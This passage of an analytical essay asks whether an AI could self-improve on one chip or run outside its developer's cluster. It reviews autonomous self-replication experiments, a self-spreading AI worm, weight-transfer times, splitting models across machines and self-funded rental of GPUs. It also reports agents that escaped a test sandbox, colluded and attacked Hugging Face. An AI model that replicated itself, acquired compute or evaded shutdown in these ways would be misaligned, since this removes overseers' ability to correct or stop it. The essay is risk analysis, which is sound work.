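In the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable ideas don't show up in experiments on small models. He separates compute-independent advances, which help both small and large models, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache, is compute-dependent. Researchers first tested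 it in 2019 on models so small that memory hardly mattered, and its value became clear only as models grew.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, a better way of encoding word order and a faster attention calculation together cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention did not reduce training compute. Josephson estimates that the gain from the transformer is 10 to 50 times at large scale, and thinks compute-dependent advances may account for 99% of the total gain so far.

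The team tested only one model size, so the evidence about larger models comes from other people's papers. The labels also depend on which resource is scarce. A gaming card running long tasks is very short of memory for the cache, so multi-query attention is useful there, even though it saves no training compute.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trends to a large 2023 training run gives a factor of 352 for an early transformer. Most of the other improvements they tested saved about the same modest amount at every size. The savings also overlapped, so using all the improvements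 together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a small model a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

Gundlach and colleagues find that small models' efficiency rose less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. This suggests that the next major advance may show little gain at any model size an AI could test on one GPU.

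However, small experiments may offer a way around this problem. The transformer's advantage was already visible, and growing with size, in models with under 30 million parameters. Training a 30-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 17 minutes at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a researcher with one GPU can train several sizes and check whether an idea helps more as the models grow. The factor of 352 is itself an extrapolation from runs like these, and trusting it means accepting that small experiments can reveal a good deal about large models.

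The transformer's history also supports this. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One modern gaming card could do the same amount of computation in under three days. So researchers found the most important compute-dependent advance at a scale that minimal hardware can now handle, although it took years of larger runs to learn how well it scaled.

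In the best-known public contest to retrain GPT-2 as fast as possible, entrants train a small version to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes about a year later. The same training run would take roughly an hour on an RTX 5090, so an AI with one card could try about two dozen ideas a day. Muon, a replacement for the Adam method of applying corrections, was developed partly through this contest. The researcher Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024, and Moonshot used a modified version in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

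Contest results can still make small-scale progress look faster than it is. Cunningham and colleagues say algorithmic progress has cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 since 2019. Byrnes breaks down a similar cost saving and attributes only a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms. Entrants also tune their programs to one small target, and some of their tricks won't work elsewhere.

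Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that companies can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s equal about 25 Rubins or 250 RTX 5090s. Davidson may well be right about the companies, but an AI on one chip couldn't run most of the experiments he has in mind.

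### The software intelligence explosion

Forethought's essay makes the best-known case that an AI could improve very quickly without new hardware. Its scenario starts when AI can do every part of AI research. Training such a system takes so much more compute than running it that the company that trained it can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies or more. These copies improve the software, so the same chips can run more copies or smarter ones, which improve the software further.

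Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, who doubles efficiency after two papers, or two months. There are then two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doubling times add up to eight months. In theory efficiency would then be infinite, though in reality some physical limit would stop it first.

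Forethought sums this up in one number, the returns to software research, or *r*. This is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (It isn't the same quantity as the *r* in the sum used for Yudkowsky's dominoes, but the threshold is again 1.) Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four go like this:

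| *r* | Days for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Progress speeds up |

Epoch AI estimates that *r* is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. On balance, these estimates favour an explosion, but they are based on the number of human researchers in a field as a proxy for research effort, and Forethought admits that they are rough.

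The main objection is again that researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This is true if small experiments are as informative as large ones, but the reply is much weaker if the best ideas show their value only at large scale, because companies would have to keep running large experiments.

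The formula for *r* doesn't require a large cluster, but the speed of the first doubling depends on one. Suppose that 100,000 copies could double the efficiency of AI software in a month. If speed is proportional to the number of copies, one copy on one machine would need over 8,000 years. That estimate is too high because the 100,000 copies would duplicate much of each other's work. If they achieve only as much as 316 independent copies (the square root of 100,000), one copy would need 26 years. An explosion might eventually follow, but others would have had those 26 years to start one first.

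### Evidence from the large companies

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much more research gets done when the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score used earlier, rises by one point
- how many points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is roughly 6.5

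For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product has to exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%. They estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6, but they add that the figure has been rising. They published this in September 2026, and later evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research a good deal.

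METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main result is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.

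*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another estimate by Anthropic, of how much of its research Claude does. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. The share was under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. A model may be too generous when it grades its own contribution, but that would not easily explain such a large rise in six months.

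The systems seem better at engineering than at choosing what to study. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complicated debugging. One study they cite found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, while another found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. According to the science communication group Globaia, METR concluded that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic see "signs of life".

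*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that there is too little evidence to forecast how AI self-improvement will develop. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to rule out in advance and hard to detect.

### The same researcher with one chip

All of this evidence comes from AIs with enormous amounts of hardware. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

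Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple way to think about what an AI loses without that hardware. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Algorithms are only one source of a company's progress, so to double overall progress without more chips for experiments, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. By the formula, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12.

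By this formula, an AI with hardly any chips would progress even more slowly. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, or about 3 million RTX 5090s. Even if an AI on one RTX 5090 could do as much thinking as the whole company, it would find better algorithms about 1,700 times more slowly, because √3,000,000 is about 1,700. The formula can't be trusted over such a huge range, and Anthropic doesn't use all its chips for experiments. But a lone AI would also have far less labour, so the real gap is probably larger.

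The AI might still get lucky and find a much better method. One that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would cut training time by a factor of 352 or more at this scale, from 770 years to about two. The AI would have to identify the method with tests on small models, trust that it would still work at a size it had never tried, and solve the memory problem. Byrnes expects some human researcher to do roughly this, and an AI that could try two dozen ideas a day without getting tired might have a better chance than most people. But the large companies can run the same search with thousands of times as many experiments.

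An AI on a gaming card would usually improve faster by downloading a newer open-weight model than by training itself. Self-training on one card is unlikely to match the jump from Qwen3.6 27B to Qwen3.8 27B, which more than tripled the score on one test of software engineering in four months. The AI could pass its notes and tools to the new model, but that model might not have the same goals. A seed AI would face a milder version of this problem every time it rewrote itself, although it could read the new code before running it.

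## Where could a model run outside its developer's cluster?

An AI that can't improve much on one chip could try to get more chips. It could copy itself to other machines, spread one large model across many of them, or rent hardware as any customer does. It could also stay in its developer's data centre and do more from there. Writers on seed AI rarely discussed this step at length, because a 40 MB program can run almost anywhere. A trained model needs enough memory to hold its weights.

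### Models that install copies of themselves

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether a model could carry out every step of moving to another machine without human help. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to gain access to a second machine and set up a working model there. The agent had to transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and check the result. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered questions.

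Earlier studies skipped the first step or tested the steps separately. Air and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target in 2025, and it replicated itself in 70% of runs. RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year, separately covers obtaining resources, obtaining weights, installing them and staying in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would pass such a task about half the time.

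Palisade's main results were:

| Model | Where it ran | What it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | Itself | 0 of 25 runs |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | Itself | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | Itself | 16 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | Itself | 9 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 |

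The A100 is an NVIDIA server chip from 2020, here with 80 GB of memory, so the first three models ran on minimal hardware. The counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which were 11 of 59 for Qwen3.6-27B and 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4.

The two 35-billion-parameter models are one generation apart. The older one succeeded in 0 of 25 runs and the newer one in 4 of 31, which is weak evidence of progress on its own. If the models were equally good, all four successes would come from the newer one about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger for an earlier step, gaining full control of the second machine, which the older model did in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%.

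Almost all of the improvement in Anthropic's models was in setting up the copy. Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out within nine months, all gained control of the second machine nearly every time. They produced a working copy in 6%, 16% and 81% of runs, respectively.

Air and colleagues also say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded a third of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session and move a model of about 119 GB, while Qwen3.6-27B moved a smaller model and used a fresh session of itself for that part.

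Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB chip. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction. The model set up a copy of itself on the second machine, that copy set up another on the third, and the copy on the third set up one on the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting all four machines for that long would cost $15 to $27.

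A single chain can't show how often this would work. In a larger set of controlled runs with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each step had a different target, so the rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder.

### The capable model and the mobile one

Opus 4.6 was by far the best at installing a model, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead. If it had started a chain in which each installed model installed the next, the first installation would have had an 81% chance of success. Every later one would have depended on a Qwen model that succeeded 19% of the time or less.

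Even if a frontier model had its weights, it would need a much larger machine to move to. A model of Grok 5's estimated size, for example, would fill eleven Rubin GPUs. A frontier model could instead distil itself into a small model, but that model would be weaker and might not share the original's goals.

Air and colleagues made the test easy in several ways. Each target machine had one deliberate weakness and no defences. The instructions named the target and told the model to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try this unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Most importantly for hardware, every target had enough GPU memory and disk space. Few servers on the internet do, and Air and colleagues think finding a suitable one is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

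The paper adds that the two successful small models would fit on an RTX 5090, so a gaming PC could be enough for self-replication. This is plausible but untested. The models would fit only if quantised to around 4 bits per parameter, and the experiments used chips with 80 GB of memory. When runs failed after copying had begun, the usual causes were slow transfers and running out of room for text. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, which leaves much less room for text, and some quantised models do badly on long texts, so I expect a lower success rate on that card.

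### One GPU for many machines

A program can spread to machines that can't hold the model it relies on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) confined to a sealed test network of 33 virtual machines. The worm's decisions came from an unmodified open-weight model that fits on one 80 GB A100 GPU. Only machines with a suitable GPU need to hold the model. Copies on other machines, including small household devices, send queries to the model and act on the replies.

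In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. Its model ran on 30 GPUs that the researchers supplied, so the worm did not have to run the model on the machines it reached. Guan and colleagues tested that ability separately. When they gave the agent access to a machine with a GPU, it installed and started the model there in 22 of 32 tries. Copying only the program, which could then use a model running elsewhere, succeeded in 30 of 32 tries.

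Sharing a GPU saves memory but limits how many copies can run at once. With the weights loaded, an A100 had room for about three simultaneous requests, and a 96 GB card had room for about six. If twenty copies shared one A100 and all sent requests at the same time, most would have to wait.

Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. They divided NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by typical chip prices. That revenue includes networking equipment, so the true number may be lower. A few very large companies use many of the chips.

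### How long the weights take to travel

The time to transfer a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 54 GB file has 432 billion bits, so it takes 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes, at 1 Gbit/s. The table also gives times for 100 Mbit/s, which is closer to a home connection.

| What moves | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million lines of source code | 40 MB | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
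| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade stored it | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 6 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 3 TB | 67 hours | 6.7 hours |

For a small model, the transfer takes up little of the copying time. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, much of it spent finding a way in and installing software. Even a frontier model could be transferred over a fast connection in less than a working day. A developer can make the transfer much slower by limiting how quickly data can leave the building. At 10 Mbit/s, 3 TB takes four weeks.

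An open-weight model can be set up on a new machine without copying its weights from the old one. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead. Only the agent's instructions, tools and notes then have to be transferred, and these are tiny compared with the weights.

### Splitting one model across the internet

If no single machine has enough memory, each of several machines could hold part of the model. The first machine runs the first few layers and sends its result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. For a network with a width of 8,192, each result is only about 16 KB and takes just over a millisecond to send at 100 Mbit/s.

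Distance causes most of the delay. A message between two machines on the internet might take 50 ms to arrive, however short it is. Ignoring the time for the arithmetic:

tokens per second = 1 / (number of machines × delay per message)

If a model is split across ten machines and each transfer between them takes 50 ms, it produces 1 / (10 × 0.05), or two tokens per second. The machines can't start the next token early, because it depends on the one before. Faster chips would make little difference, because the delay is in the network. Better cables can't help much either, since light in a glass fibre covers only about 10,000 km in 50 ms.

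Data centres also often split models by dividing the work within each layer. This typically takes two exchanges per layer, so a model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3 70B, needs 160 exchanges for every token. These exchanges take very little time between chips in the same server, but over the internet, at 50 ms each, they would take eight seconds per token.

A frontier model would run even more slowly on scattered gaming PCs. A model of Grok 5's estimated size, spread over 94 RTX 5090s, would take 4.7 seconds per token, or 54 days for a million-token task. A single server with enough ordinary memory to hold the model would be a better choice, since it would finish the same task in about three days.

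Such a network can produce more if its machines work on many texts at once, each at a different stage. The total output may then be high even though each text advances slowly. Having a small model guess the next few tokens also helps. If each pass yields four tokens, the ten machines produce eight tokens per second instead of two.

Petals, which Alexander Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, runs large models on volunteers' GPUs in this way. In one test, 14 servers in Europe and North America ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about 0.8 tokens per second. The formula gives 1.4 tokens per second for 14 machines with a 50 ms delay at each, not counting computation time, so it is about right.

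Training over the internet is harder, because the machines have to combine their corrections to every parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each machine would need nearly three minutes to send its 20 GB of corrections, at 16 bits each, over a 1 Gbit/s connection. In ordinary training, the machines exchange corrections after every step, and there may be hundreds of thousands of steps. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023 by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results.

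In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Training took 42 days and used up to 14 servers at a time, spread across three continents. By the 6ND rule it used 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Each server had eight H100s, well beyond minimal hardware. In this method every server holds the whole model and everything needed to train it, about 160 GB for a model of this size. Adding servers therefore speeds up training but doesn't allow a larger model, and one with 6 trillion parameters would need 96 TB at every site.

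Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, since each machine can attempt problems on its own and needs only enough memory to run the model. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. Contributors' machines produced the attempts, and a central group of chips updated the weights. For the larger INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a single cluster of 512 GPUs.

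### Renting

Cloud companies already have machines with enough memory and fast links, so an AI with money could avoid most of these problems. METR (2024) analyzed rogue replication, in which AI agents spread and support themselves outside human control, and found no decisive barrier to their growing to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. METR had expected such agents to struggle to earn money, and to get GPUs without legal standing, but changed its mind on both points. It estimated that 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

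More recent prices make the larger figure look doubtful. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour in 2026, and that of two H100s at $5 to $8. An income of $100 million a year would rent 5,700 to 11,400 A100s around the clock. If each A100 could run three agents, as in Guan and colleagues' tests, that would be enough for 17,000 to 34,000 agents. These agents would use small models, and each may be worth much less than a person. Thousands of human-equivalents seem possible on that income, but millions would require far more money or far more efficient models.

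An AI that starts with only $1,000 could rent an A100 for three to six weeks before it had to earn the rent, which is about $1 to $2 an hour. The chip reads about 2 TB per second from memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can generate at most 37 tokens per second when it serves one customer at a time. At $3 per million tokens, the price of Qwen3.8 27B, it would earn about 40 cents an hour. To cover the rent, it would have to serve many customers at once, as companies do, or find work that pays much better than selling tokens.

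A model that earned more than the rent on its hardware could use the surplus to start more copies of itself. Suppose each copy earns $3 an hour, the rent is $1.50 an hour, and a new copy needs a week's rent in advance. Each copy then saves enough for another in a week, so the number of copies doubles weekly. If the rent rises to $2.70, doubling takes nine weeks, and at $3 growth stops.

So the growth of such an AI depends heavily on the price of compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued that compute will become more expensive. One reason to expect this is that people will pay more for a chip when an AI can do more valuable work on it, so rents should move towards what the best available models can earn. An AI that earns less per chip would then be outbid. The A100 still rents for $1 to $2 an hour six years after its release, which suggests that even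 old chips hold their value.

New factories could push prices down again, and chips that are too old for the largest models may stay fairly cheap.

### Staying where the hardware is

A frontier model could also act from the cluster where it already runs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

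The evidence suggests that the models themselves never left OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI launched the agents, set their budgets, and used separate containers in its own research environment for the tests. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests because they came from an OpenAI server. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs.

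The agents did use a machine at an outside cloud company, but they used it to run commands and reach the internet, which doesn't require the model to be on that machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own sandboxes work similarly, as virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses.

The agents also got more computing power for their work without renting or moving to new GPUs. They shared discoveries, which pooled the computing power of separate test runs. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. This resembles bootstrapping, except that OpenAI was paying for all the computing power. At the customer prices implied by Li and Bye's estimates, 700 frontier agents would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million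 a day. METR used about $400,000 of API credits in six days just to analyse what the agents had done.

The disadvantage of staying is that somebody else can switch the AI off. Activity on the agents' message board fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July. After OpenAI noticed the suspicious behaviour on 19 July, it began stopping the remaining tests and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. However, people don't always switch an AI off when they could. OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test on 27 June and decided that they didn't need to stop it.

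The incident is poor evidence that an AI could start from minimal hardware. These agents began with frontier models, a large cluster and budgets that let many of them run for days, and they were trying to cheat on a test rather than escape. The incident does support the earlier point that a dangerous AI may not need to start from minimal hardware. A frontier model that moved to a single chip would lose most of its speed and probably much of its ability, and it would mainly gain independence from the people who can turn it off.
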